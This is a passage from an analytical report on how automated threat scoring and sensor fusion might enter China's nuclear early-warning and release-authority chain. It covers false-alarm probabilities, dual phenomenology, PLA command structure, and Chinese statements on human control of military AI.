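Here zᵢⱼ is missile i's share of the points on indicator j, and eⱼ is the indicator's entropy, a measure of how evenly the missiles share the points. If all ten have equal shares, eⱼ is 1 and the indicator cannot help rank them, so it gets no weight. The further eⱼ falls below 1, the more weight the indicator gets. The final weights are 60 per cent expert opinion and 40 per cent entropy.

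In the example, importance gets a weight of 0.44, time 0.17, height 0.16, speed 0.13 and radar cross-section 0.10. The figure for radar cross-section is inconsistent with the formula, because the experts gave it 0.19 and 60 per cent of that is already 0.114. The error is too small to explain the overall order, but it suggests nobody checked the numbers closely.

Finally, the software multiplies each share by its weight and adds up the results. Four of the ten missiles show how this works:

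| Missile | Importance grade | Seconds to impact | Greatest height (km) | Speed (km/s) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range ballistic | 0 | 1,120 | 1,450 | 6.6 | 0.125 |
| Hypersonic | 2 | 1,400 | 75 | 7.4 | 0.111 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 2 | 550 | 680 | 4.8 | 0.107 |
| Short-range ballistic | 9 | 250 | 225 | 2.1 | 0.060 |

The short-range missile will land in about four minutes, long before the other three, but it ranks last because headquarters places little value on its target. The ranking depends mainly on this importance grade, which people chose and which alone supplies more than half of the top missile's score.

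The scores then guide a program that learned by trial and error how to share out interceptors. With 20 interceptors for the ten missiles, it assigned three to the top-scoring missile and one to the short-range missile. In the largest test, with 35 missiles and 50 interceptors, it produced a plan in 0.22 seconds, while an older search method took 137 seconds and found a worse one. In the smallest test, the older method found a better plan but needed 22 seconds. Speed matters in missile defence because interceptors have to launch within moments.

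The paper does not make clear whose defences it describes. Its example interceptors are American, and it calls the attackers "red" and the defenders "blue". In Chinese exercises red is normally the PLA's own side, so the authors may be modelling how the United States would defend itself against Chinese missiles.

The general approach is common in Chinese air and missile defence research. *Techniques for Threat Assessment Based on Intuitionistic Fuzzy Reasoning* (Lei, Wang and Wang, 2007) uses fuzzy rules to score 20 example groups of air and space targets. *Ballistic Missile Threat Assessment Based on AHP-Entropy Mode* (Luo, Liu and Zhu, 2012), from the Air Force Engineering University, combines expert weights with entropy to rank ballistic missiles by threat. *基于IVSFS的作战威胁人机协同评估框架* ("A human-machine framework for assessing combat threats"; Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines sensor data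 with expert judgements that can record hesitation and abstention.

Luo Kaiping and Li Yijun's *Target-tracked prioritization to surveille ballistic missiles* (2009) comes closest to the work of a warning centre. It uses six indicators to rank which missiles an early warning system should track first when many are in flight, even if some information is missing. Any radar would need such a ranking in a large attack, because it can send out only so many pulses per second. An error in the ranking would also affect every later step, since a missile that gets little radar time will have a poor track and an uncertain impact point.

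### Plans from the defence industry

*Prospect and Key Technology Analysis of Future Intelligent Cross Domain Elastic Defense* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2022), a defence-industry paper, proposes combining these pieces in one system. Its lead author, Wang Bolan, is a vice-president of the Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology, a state developer of missiles and rockets. She was also deputy head of an expert group under the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, so her views probably reach people who decide what to fund.

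The proposal would link sensors in space, in the air, on land and at sea in a single warning network. Software would align their data, match the tracks, recognise the targets, and use learning algorithms to infer the enemy's intent. A shared central network would give every command centre the same picture and help it allocate resources, while local networks would pass the results to individual sensors and weapons. If an attack destroyed one unit, the system would reconfigure itself to work without it. That would be attractive for nuclear warning because China has few satellites.

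Wang Bolan and colleagues expect development in three stages. AI would first improve separate functions of existing equipment, including target recognition and threat ranking. Designers would then integrate these functions and add unmanned vehicles and "intelligent" missiles. Eventually, sensors and weapons across all domains would connect and cooperate largely on their own. Wang and colleagues want to cut the time from observation to strike to almost nothing, but they also want to combine the strengths of human commanders and machines.

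The paper describes an ambition more than an engineering plan. It contains no tests or timetable, and many of the examples it follows are American, including the Pentagon's project to connect sensors and weapons across all its services. It acknowledges that integrated operations of this kind were at an early stage in Chinese air defence in 2022, and that researchers were still exploring how to use AI in them. It covers defence against aircraft, drones and missiles and does not discuss nuclear retaliation, but the same network could supply tracks to a nuclear warning centre. The network would include some cross-checking, because the paper calls for software that compares intelligence from different sources as well as merging it.

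### Origin, scale and intent

An attack assessment requires much more than a ranked list of missiles, because it also has to cover who launched them, how large the attack is and what it is for.

The five indicators that Xie and colleagues use do not cover a missile's origin. The roughly forty indicators in the review by Song and colleagues don't cover it either, though they include a ship's displacement and the weather. If an ICBM is launched from Montana, a satellite that sees the launch can establish which country fired it. If a missile is launched from a submarine in the Pacific, neither the launch point nor sensor readings of the missile's path show which country owned the submarine, because more than one country operates submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

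The scores don't reflect the size of an attack. The software divides each missile's points by the total, so the scores always add up to about 1, whether there are ten missiles or two hundred. The entropy formula also can't handle a single missile, because it divides by ln n, which is zero when n is 1. A lone missile may be the hardest case for a nuclear warning centre, since it could be an accident, a test gone wrong or the start of something larger. Song and colleagues list the number of units as a typical indicator only for ground combat.

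The "intent" category in their review consists mostly of height, speed, distance, heading and time to arrival. These can show where a missile is going, but not whether it carries a nuclear warhead, whether anyone authorised the launch, or whether more will follow. The review does list the enemy's actual purpose as an indicator, but again as typical only for urban and ground fighting. The learning algorithms that Wang Bolan and colleagues propose would need examples in which the enemy's intent is known. Exercises and past air battles could provide some, but none from a nuclear attack.

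Software could still do much of this assessment. A strike meant to disarm China would probably involve many warheads, aimed at silos, command posts and radars and timed to arrive close together. Counting tracks, tracing them back to their launch points and comparing their predicted targets with a map of Chinese forces are ordinary calculations that a computer would do much faster than a staff could. The result would show whether the pattern fits a disarming strike. Leaders would have to weigh that result against what they know about the political situation.

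The pattern would also have to come from real missiles. In the American false alarm of 1979, it came from a training scenario. The classifiers and scoring methods in these papers could have labelled every simulated warhead correctly and ranked them sensibly without showing that the attack wasn't real.

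## Would automated fusion reduce false alarms or hide them?

American officers exposed the false alarm of 1979 by checking directly with their satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. They could do this because the training scenario that caused the alarm had entered the system downstream of the sensors, and each sensor's own report was still available. Dual phenomenology, the American rule that infrared satellites and radar must each confirm an attack, requires such a check.

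The rule works only if the two sources fail for different reasons. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty outside Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported five American ICBMs at its highest level of confidence. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a U.S. Defense Department body, protocol required him to report the attack immediately, but he judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which doesn't produce the radar echo of five warheads in space, so a radar looking in the right direction could have exposed the error. A second satellite with a similar view might have picked up the same reflection and seemed to confirm the attack.

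Agreement between two sensors can also mislead. An article on the website China-US Focus cites Russia's 1995 alert as an example of the risk of mistaken nuclear use. Russian radar operators had detected a Norwegian research rocket. The rocket produced a real plume and a real radar echo, so satellites and radars could both have reported it correctly, and someone would still have had to work out that it was not an attack.

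### What independence is worth

Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each give one false alarm in 1,000 days. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely, both will err on the same day about once in a million days:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that one fault in 10,000 days affects both at once, perhaps because a program that handles both sets of data has a bug. The joint error rate becomes:

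1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 101/1,000,000

The shared fault occurs only once in 27 years and barely changes how reliable each sensor looks on its own, but it makes joint false alarms about a hundred times more likely.

How far a leader should believe an alarm also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack, given an alarm) = P(alarm, given an attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

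If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in ten million, there would be one attack on average in ten million days. An independent pair of sensors would produce ten false alarms in that time. If the pair detects 99 per cent of attacks, about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real (0.99 out of 10.99). With the shared fault, there would be about 1,010 false alarms, and only about 0.1 per cent of alarms would be real.

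The table extends the example to a single sensor and to sensors that give false alarms a tenth as often. All the figures are invented, and the detection rate is 99 per cent in every row.

| Arrangement | False alarms in ten million days | Chance that an alarm is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Two independent sensors | 10 | 9% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault | 1,010 | 0.1% |
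| Two better sensors, independent | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two better sensors with a shared fault | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Better sensors and classifiers make a joint alarm far more reliable when the channels are independent. But if both channels still ran through the same faulty program, leaders could trust a joint alarm hardly any more than before, even if each sensor's false alarms had been cut by 90 per cent.

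Two classifiers can make the same mistake even without a shared bug, because their developers trained them on the same simulator. Cueing, in which a satellite alert directs a radar to search part of the sky, also links the errors. If the radar lowers its threshold there, a false satellite alert might raise the chance of a false radar confirmation from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Joint errors would then occur once in 10,000 days, about as often as with the shared bug.

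The assumed chance of attack matters just as much. If it rises to one in 1,000 per day during a war scare, an alarm from the independent pair is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and one from the pair with the shared fault about 91 per cent. About one in eleven alarms from the second pair would still be false, at a time when leaders would be most inclined to believe them.

### The case that China lacks the safeguard

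Richter and Tom argue that China's warning posture probably lacks dual phenomenology. China has the equipment for it, but they think the PLA is seeking a faster alternative.

Their argument starts with the PLA's emphasis on speed. They report that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as prerequisites for developing the nuclear force, and contains very little about false alarms. They also mention an office director at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy who received praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

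Richter and Tom find that Chinese authors mostly propose engineering solutions to prevent false alarms. They cite the Air Force Early Warning Academy's work on infrared false targets and a 2021 method by Liu Hongliang and two co-authors that combines several scans and counts only readings close to the position predicted from the track. They find no comparably specific proposals for political or regulatory safeguards, and infer that the PLA may prefer technical fixes because procedural ones could slow its response.

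Fusion can make an alarm hard to trace to a sensor. Under Dempster's rule, for example, two sensors that each assign 0.78 to "warhead" and leave the rest uncommitted give a fused belief of about 0.95. One sensor that assigns 0.95, paired with another that has detected nothing and leaves everything uncommitted, also gives 0.95. Dual phenomenology would accept the first alarm, at least if 0.78 counted as confirmation, and reject the second. An officer who saw only the fused figure could not tell the two cases apart. Richter and Tom think that operators short of time might rely on a high-confidence fused verdict instead of checking whether two separately assessed sensors agree.

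They add that some Chinese analysts expect AI itself to distinguish real alarms from false ones, so the PLA could see better software as a replacement for the second confirmation. They do not think China is likely to automate retaliation, but they are concerned about the information that reaches the people who decide.

They accept that China could fuse data and still have a dual phenomenology rule, and that secrecy makes it difficult to judge with high confidence. They would think such a rule more likely if they saw evidence that fused results play only an advisory or supporting role, so that operators probably check other sensors before reporting to leaders. Evidence of "dual algorithms", or separate assessments for each type of sensor, would also make it more likely, as would more discussion of false alarms in strategic warning, either by leaders or in political writing. They find few of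 these signs in Chinese journals or public debate.

### Testing the argument

The evidence for a single fused verdict is thin. Richter and Tom cite three papers for it: the three-page article from the Korla test complex and two papers, from 2017 and 2018, that share two authors, Li Changxi and Lin Han, and use the same type of fuzzy neural network. The 2018 paper therefore adds little independent confirmation. For the optimism about AI, Richter and Tom cite the earlier China Brief survey and one article from 2022.

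Fusion research is also weak evidence about command procedures, because a military can fuse data and still require separate confirmation from different types of sensor. The U.S. Defense Department was already sponsoring work on data fusion in the 1980s, and it still has a dual phenomenology rule. A warning centre could use fused data to track a missile more accurately but require separate satellite and radar results before telling leaders that an attack was under way. When fusion combines each sensor's results instead of raw data, those separate results already exist, and the screen could show them beside the fused figure.

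Some fused labels may also be meant for missile defence crews, who have little reason to ask for two independent confirmations. Richter and Tom conclude that Chinese work on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft is probably meant for air and missile defence. The same could be true of some ballistic missile papers.

The lack of procedural proposals is also weak evidence, because engineers writing about sunlight on clouds rarely discuss who must approve a nuclear launch. China might also keep a confirmation rule secret, since an enemy that knew the rule could try to block one of the two sensors. Suppose open sources would have a 95 per cent chance of being silent if China had such a rule, and a 99 per cent chance if it did not. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should then put the chance that China has no rule at only about 51 per cent.

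The anecdote about the praised director is ambiguous because "security measures" could mean encryption or checks on whether an order is genuine, and neither tests whether an attack is real. Logan and Saunders concluded in November 2025 that the PLA had not yet shifted to launch on warning. If they are right, it may not have settled its rules for confirming an attack.

The authoritative 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* requires confirmation of an enemy launch before an early counterstrike. The passage quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) does not specify what counts as confirmation. Detection by two independent sensors would meet the requirement, but a commander might think that a high-confidence assessment from fused data did too.

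Geography supports Richter and Tom's conclusion better than the journal papers do. Satellites would give an alert three to four minutes after an American ICBM was launched, but Chinese radars would not detect the missile until about twenty minutes after launch. Waiting for radar confirmation would take roughly sixteen minutes of a half-hour flight and leave less than ten for everything else. A PLA planner could want dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation by two types of sensor, and still decide that it takes too long.

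On this evidence, Richter and Tom explain persuasively how a fused verdict could weaken the safeguard and why the PLA might be tempted to rely on one, but they give much less reason to believe that the PLA has decided to do without a second confirmation.

### Missed attacks against false alarms

Requiring two confirmations has another drawback, because an attack goes unconfirmed if either sensor misses it. If each sensor alone detects 99 per cent of attacks and their misses are independent, a system that requires both to report an attack would miss about one in 50. A system that accepts a report from either would miss only one in 10,000, but with the false alarm rates used earlier it would produce a false alarm about every 500 days instead of every million days. The misses might not be independent during an attack, since an enemy could destroy or jam a satellite before launching, and requiring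 both sensors to report might then prevent any confirmation.

How to balance these errors depends on how bad each would be. In a simple model, launching makes sense only if:

P(attack) > F / (F + M)

Here F is the harm from launching on a false alarm and M is the harm from failing to launch during a real attack. If the two harms are equal, leaders need to be more than 50 per cent sure that an attack is real before launching. If a mistaken launch is ten times worse, they need to be about 91 per cent sure. If failing to launch is ten times worse, about 9 per cent is enough, which is close to the probability the independent pair gives on a quiet day. M is largest for a state that would lose nearly all its missiles by waiting, and much smaller for one with submarines and mobile launchers that would survive.

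The United States does not balance false warnings against alert time the same way everywhere. According to Hayes, its doctrine for warning regional forces accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert them. That tradeoff is easier to justify when a false warning sends troops to shelter than when it could start a nuclear war.

The best-known evidence about Chinese preferences comes from Lora Saalman's work for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Her 2018 *Fear of False Negatives* describes a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings. A false negative is a missed attack, as opposed to a false alarm, or "false positive". According to Richter and Tom's summary, Saalman found that Chinese authors, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with solving the problem of false negatives.

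The review covered many texts, but not necessarily many about nuclear warning. Saalman describes most of the technical research as methodical work on using AI and autonomy to improve existing military equipment. It came from institutions including China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, but also the Academy of Armored Forces Engineering and a laboratory for special fibre optics. The comparison with American writing is also uneven, since engineers naturally write about detecting more targets, while military analysts have more reason to write about the consequences of a mistake.

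Saalman's "false negative" is also broader than a sensor error. In an interview a few months later (Gady 2018, *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*), she defined it as failing to anticipate and respond quickly enough to an incoming attack. She connected it with a general fear that another power's new technology or precision strike would catch China off guard, and gave the example of developing hypersonic weapons to match American and Russian ones. A state can have that fear without deciding that its warning software should tolerate more false alarms.

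She told Gady that Chinese planners also recognise the danger of a false positive, especially one caused by false information entering their systems. She thinks this partly explains China's interest in quantum encryption, which could protect the links that carry warning data. Encryption would make it harder for someone to feed both channels the same false report, but it would not prevent false alarms caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. She also found relatively little discussion of keeping a human in the loop in the technical and strategic journals she surveyed, though a Chinese speaker at that year's Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, called it necessary.

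Later writing only partly fits the 2018 finding. Richter and Tom's account of the 2020 textbook, which emphasizes speed, supports it. But the Air Force Early Warning Academy's papers on false alarms appeared in 2019 and 2020, and Liu Hongliang's method followed in 2021. That year, an article in *PLA Daily* also cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation.

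Saalman's 2026 study for SIPRI also describes more recent Chinese concern about error. In 2022 Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University suggested that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. In 2025 Lu Chuanying, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, warned that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could complicate decisions and make people doubt the systems in an emergency. Similar hopes and fears appear outside China, for example in Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

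These later examples show that Chinese authors take false alarms seriously, but not whether the balance of concern between the two kinds of error has changed since 2018. They are a few papers chosen because they discuss false alarms, so they are not comparable with a review of 904 texts on military AI in general. The larger surveys of the 2020s covered the PLA's use of AI or its fear of American AI, and did not compare concern about the two errors.

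In 2024, Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, criticised the Biden administration's nuclear strategy in a South China Morning Post opinion article, *Why China's 'no first use' policy requires more nuclear weapons*. He argued that false alarms could become more likely if all nuclear powers raised the readiness of their forces, and recalled that a rising Moon could look like a missile attack on early long-range radars. The Moon is an awkward example for dual phenomenology because the Air Force Early Warning Academy's review lists it among the things that can fool infrared satellites too.

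To Richter and Tom, the passage appears to criticise China's own posture indirectly. That is possible, since a retired officer might prefer not to criticise the PLA openly, but the passage concerns all nuclear powers and the article does not mention China's early warning system. Zhou mainly argues that China needs enough warheads to survive a first strike and retaliate. Such a force would also make it less risky to wait for a second sensor to confirm a warning.

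Higher missile readiness makes a false alarm more dangerous because leaders can act on it before anyone discovers the mistake, but it does not make a satellite more likely to misread a cloud. In a 2026 talk at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Tong Zhao raised a related concern about China, that preparing for prompt launch could make technical and operational errors more likely and more serious. When China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, officers would have had hours to find such an error.

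## How would automated warning fit a release authority held at the top?

The officers who check a Chinese warning for errors would not decide how to respond to it. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, concludes that both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must authorise any use of nuclear weapons and any increase in their alert level. The CMC is the Party body that commands the PLA, and the Standing Committee is the seven people who lead the Communist Party. Cunningham cites a 2015 book from the Academy of Military Science's press, and a photo caption in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (Cunningham, 2023) gives the same rule.

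Getting so many people to agree would be difficult during an attack. Suppose each member of the Standing Committee had a 90 per cent chance of answering in time, and their chances were independent. All seven would answer less than half the time:

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

Xi Jinping leads both bodies, and China's constitution gives the CMC chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. In a sudden attack he might therefore decide alone, or with whoever was beside him, but this is an inference from his position. Outsiders do not know whose agreement he would need if he had only minutes to decide.

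### From Beijing to the launch crew

Cunningham thinks an order would probably go from the CMC to its Joint Operations Command Centre, where Xi has held the title of commander-in-chief since 2016. It would then pass to Rocket Force headquarters in north-west Beijing, to a missile base, and down through a brigade and a battalion to a launch company. The exact route is her inference, but the CMC's central control is better documented. Regulations from 1967 put the missile force's deployments and operations directly under the CMC. The PLA's regional commands can direct some conventional missile units, but only the CMC can command nuclear ones.

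Orders can also skip levels. By the early 2000s the missile force, then called the Second Artillery, had an automated command network that could reach a brigade, a battalion or a launch company directly. If an attack destroyed a missile base, headquarters could still command the units under that base. Cunningham attributes this ability to "top leaders" in her summary, but in her detailed account the direct link starts at Rocket Force headquarters, so it is not clear whether Xi could send an order straight to a launch crew.

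This command network is older than the current interest in AI. The PLA decided to develop it some time after 1973, and the early obstacles were unreliable computers and difficulty entering Chinese text. In a missile test in October 1985, a microcomputer that could handle Chinese characters transmitted the commander's spoken instructions. By about 1998 every unit had the system. According to a 2004 PLA textbook, it transmits commands, fuses intelligence and monitors launches in real time. Distant commanders can watch launch preparations on live video. If every link fails, officers can carry orders to the missile units in person.

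In nuclear command and control, negative control prevents a launch without a valid order, and positive control ensures that a valid order leads to a launch. Cunningham finds that Chinese leaders have put negative control first, even when this made the force easier to destroy. In peacetime they kept most warheads away from the missiles, in a depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province. They continued to do so even though China had probably developed technical locks that made the separation unnecessary.

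The only known alert of China's nuclear force shows why a leader might care who can order one. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, Marshal Lin Biao put the whole PLA on alert, apparently including its first nuclear missile units. Lin was Mao Zedong's chosen successor and was running the armed forces. Historians have little reliable information about what he intended, and the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang points out that the missiles could not have reached a Soviet city.

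Parts of Cunningham's account are out of date. In 2019 she thought China was probably a decade away from being able to launch on warning, but Logan and Saunders found in November 2025 that it had a rudimentary version of everything it needed. Launching on warning requires warheads to be on the missiles already, not stored in a mountain in Shaanxi. If China now keeps some warheads on missiles, as SIPRI estimated in 2024, its leaders have given up one form of negative control over those weapons and must rely more on locks, codes and trusted crews.

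### The people around Xi

The CMC that took office in October 2022 had seven members, including Xi. By the end of January 2026, five of them had lost their posts or come under investigation. On 24 January, China's defence ministry announced the last two investigations, into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a political officer from the missile force who ran the commission's anti-corruption work.

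The Rocket Force has had similar trouble. In July 2023 Xi replaced its two top officers with men from the navy and the air force. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the new commander, Wang Houbin, was among a group of officers expelled from the Party.

These removals matter for warning because the chief of the Joint Staff, whose department supports the command centre, would probably be one of the first people to explain a report of an attack to Xi. A newly promoted officer may be just as able as the one he replaced, but he has had less time to learn how the warning system fails. He also knows what happened to his predecessor, which may make him reluctant to tell Xi that an expensive new system cannot be trusted.

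Civilian experts may not make up for this. Cheng summarises the nuclear analyst Tong Zhao's view that an increasingly opaque circle around Xi, chosen for loyalty, has reduced discussion of nuclear policy in China. Zhao also doubts that nuclear experts' writing has much influence on the leadership's decisions. If he is right, the Chinese papers on false alarms could be sound and widely read without affecting what Xi believes about his warning system.

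His own views are hard to establish. *Assessing China's Nuclear Decision-Making* (2025), a brief from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, concludes that he probably thinks nuclear weapons bring prestige and are growing in relevance. Its judgment of what he thinks they can achieve is less certain, and it recommends that American intelligence agencies study his views of specific nuclear crises. How he would treat an uncertain warning is probably even harder to determine from outside.

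### Could anyone else order a launch?

A state that wants to launch on warning has other decisions to make besides whether to build the sensors. Logan and Saunders treat the posture as a series of design decisions, and Cheng names two that remain uncertain in China's case: how much authority leaders would delegate and how much verification they would require.

Advance delegation means leaders authorise someone else, before any attack, to order a launch under certain conditions. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders such authority in the late 1950s. Delegation makes a launch possible even if the leaders are killed or communications are lost, but it also means more people can make a disastrous mistake. Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders had delegated nuclear authority. Any such arrangement would be secret, so China's long record of strict control is a stronger reason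 to doubt that one exists than the lack of evidence.

Each possible arrangement would give warning software a different job:

| Arrangement | Who acts on a warning | What the software would have to provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No delegation | Top leaders order both the alert and the launch | An assessment that leaders can understand in minutes |
| Delegated alert | The Rocket Force raises readiness; leaders order any launch | An early warning, even if it is sometimes wrong |
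| Conditional delegation | A commander may launch if set conditions apply | A ruling on whether the conditions apply |
| Automated retaliation | Nobody | The assessment and the order |

Letting an automated system change the alert level, even if it could not order a launch, would break the rule that top leaders must authorise any such change. In a crisis, a false alarm could also lead China to prepare its missiles, and American commanders might detect the preparations by satellite and mistake them for the start of an attack.

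Automation could matter most if leaders delegated release authority conditionally. They would have to write the conditions in advance, and a vague condition such as "if the country is under nuclear attack" would leave the commander to interpret it. A precise rule might require at least 50 incoming warheads, a confidence above 0.95 from fused sensor data, and no contact with Beijing. A program could check most of these conditions. The commander would still give the order, but the program would in effect determine whether he was allowed to. Nobody has shown that China has such a rule.

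The PLA cannot send an officer with written orders to a submarine on patrol, and Wu, whom Cunningham cites, doubts that the navy can copy the missile force's arrangements for communications and warheads. Cunningham thinks these limits may lead Chinese leaders to consider delegating release authority to submarine crews. But a crew that has lost contact with Beijing would also have lost contact with the warning centre, so AI at the centre would not help the crew.

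Under its older posture, China could verify an attack by detecting nuclear explosions on its territory. The PLA began building a network to do this in 1974 and linked its reporting centres to the CMC during the 1980s. The PLA's official glossary lists several ways to detect an explosion, including seismic waves, very low-frequency sound, electromagnetic pulses and radiation. A large explosion that produces all of these is very hard to mistake for anything else. To launch on warning, the CMC would instead have to act on a prediction that explosions were about to happen.

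### Where a machine's verdict could enter

Software could affect the release decision at several points as a warning moves up the chain of command, starting at the warning centre, where programs would sort infrared sources and radar tracks. Officers there would be best placed to catch a mistake, because they could still examine the satellite and radar readings separately. But they would examine only what the program flagged, so whoever set its alarm threshold would influence which events were reported to Beijing.

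Staff at the Joint Operations Command Centre could add information that a warning centre lacks, such as intelligence about American forces and knowledge of the political crisis. A program might label the pattern of tracks "disarming strike" or "single launch". If the warning centre passed on only fused tracks, the staff could not check whether the satellite and radar data matched.

The 2004 textbook's reference to fusing intelligence does not show that China automated this step long ago. The textbook is about commanding missile units, and the information Cunningham mentions includes maps and weather data. A commander can use these to carry out a launch without any software having judged whether China was under attack.

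Xi might receive the warning by telephone, or on a screen showing the number of missiles, their origin, the time to impact and a level of confidence. Even if a general read these figures out, a program could have produced all of them. Xi would have to know to ask how many people had checked them.

Commanders can also save time after leaders have decided, as the order passes down the chain of command. Richter and Tom mention a possible example, a Rocket Force research director who was praised for removing security measures. They attribute the story to a National Defense University publication of 21 November 2025, the day the American university of that name released the study by Logan and Saunders. The story therefore probably comes from that study and is not an independent finding.

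Such praise is surprising in a force that has always put strict control first. If the measures checked that orders were genuine, the PLA may have begun to value speed more. Whatever the measures were, the case shows that a Rocket Force engineer can gain credit for saving time, and other engineers will have noticed.

### Software or subordinates?

Xi's hold on nuclear authority gives him a reason to want automated assessment. If his staff assess an attack too slowly, he must either let someone else order the launch or accept that missiles may be destroyed in their silos. Faster software would let him make the decision himself in time. On this argument, automation substitutes for delegation, so it becomes more attractive the more a leader dislikes delegating.

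A leader who distrusts his senior commanders and has removed most of them may also prefer automated warning, because its reports would pass through fewer hands and software belongs to no faction. The missile force's command network is a partial precedent. It lets senior commanders watch a distant brigade prepare for launch without relying on its officers' account. But that network only carries information and orders, while warning software would also interpret the evidence, which requires a different kind of trust.

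A single leader also needs a simpler picture than a staff does. Xi cannot examine two hundred tracks, and he has never worked in missile warning. Officers or a program must summarize the tracks in a few lines, and officers can distort that summary as easily as a program can. Officers may do so deliberately, while a program is more likely to repeat the same error.

Automated warning would still depend on subordinates, who choose the software's training data, set its thresholds and decide when it is ready for use. If an engineer lowers an alarm threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, Xi will hear of some possible attacks that the system would previously have screened out. This gives the engineer influence over a nuclear decision, although nobody has formally delegated any authority. The Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, so its leaders have good reason to object if they understand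 what the threshold does.

The PLA's habits also make it hard for leaders to know how good such software is. Cunningham cites Chinese media reports that some missile units trained to satisfy their evaluators, for example by postponing exercises until their best people were available or the weather was ideal. Warning software evaluated the same way would be tested in clear skies against familiar targets. CNAS warns that any nuclear option China's leaders choose depends on "often-corrupt" military organisations. Those organisations would also buy the software and report on its performance.

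Faults in the system could go unreported at any level. A technician might know that the program confuses a certain type of cloud with a missile plume, but his superior might describe this as a minor fault, and the next report might leave it out. Xi would then receive a confidence figure with no warning about when to doubt it. The automated figure would hide the human failure to report, and he might trust it more because it came from a machine.

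For decades, China's leaders accepted a vulnerable nuclear force in order to keep strict control over warheads, which suggests they would also refuse to let software order a launch. This history is weaker evidence of how they would treat automated attack assessment. A leader who would never let a program fire a missile might readily rely on one to judge whether an attack was under way, because he would still feel in full control. Centralised release authority therefore does little to prevent the automation of attack assessment, on which a launch order depends, though it is a strong obstacle to automating the order itself.

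### What China has promised about human control

China has made or joined several statements about human control of military AI, and has not joined others. Some apply to the order to launch, but very few apply to the assessment that comes before it.

| Statement | Main wording | Would it restrict the launch order? | Would it restrict automated assessment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's UN position paper, December 2021 | Weapon systems should stay under human control | Probably | Only if a warning system counts as part of a weapon |
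| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 (China did not endorse it) | Human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes | Yes, if the assessment is critical to the decision |
| Xi and Biden, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Not directly |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | No first use of nuclear weapons | Yes, but by ruling out a first strike, not by requiring human control | No |
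| Xi and Trump, November 2026, American account | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomy for major military actions | Yes | Possibly |
| Xi and Trump, November 2026, Chinese account | AI always under human control | In general terms | In general terms |

The most relevant wording is in the blueprint from REAIM, a series of international summits on the responsible use of AI in the military. It calls for human control over "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which follows a commitment that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. A judgement that two hundred missiles are heading for China's silos would inform a decision to retaliate, so a state that accepted the blueprint would have to keep that judgement under human control.

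Even this wording would not ban AI from a warning centre. It would mainly rule out sending leaders an assessment that no person had examined. A government could let a program classify every track and still argue that it complied, provided officers supervised the program and could overrule it. The blueprint is also not legally binding.

China's refusal to endorse the blueprint does not show that it plans to automate assessment. China had supported a more general call to action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023, and may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text or to adopting language American officials had drafted. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the document from the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

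Two months after the Seoul summit, Xi and Biden met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The two governments had held formal talks on AI in Geneva that May but apparently did not discuss nuclear decisions there.

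The Lima affirmation was the first agreement between the United States and China to connect nuclear weapons with AI. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, an American research institute, called it the first kind of nuclear agreement between the two countries, but that overlooks a 1998 agreement between Presidents Clinton and Jiang not to target nuclear weapons at each other's countries.

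The promise covers the decision but not the information behind it. Nothing in the published wording commits China to human checking of warning data, though one could reasonably argue that the promise requires some, because leaders do not really control a decision if they cannot check the assessment they receive. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase that includes warning systems but sets no testable standard. China had used almost the same language in its 2021 UN paper.

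Richter and Tom take the affirmation as a sign that both leaders recognise the need to guard against unauthorised nuclear use. Automated assessment creates a different danger. Xi could order a launch because a program had misclassified sunlight as missiles, and that launch would be authorised and decided by a human.

The 2021 paper, which China submitted to a UN conference on conventional weapons, is mainly about weapon systems. A program that labels radar tracks is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, though it might become part of one if its output went directly to a launch system. So China could follow the paper's advice and still automate everything up to the leader's briefing.

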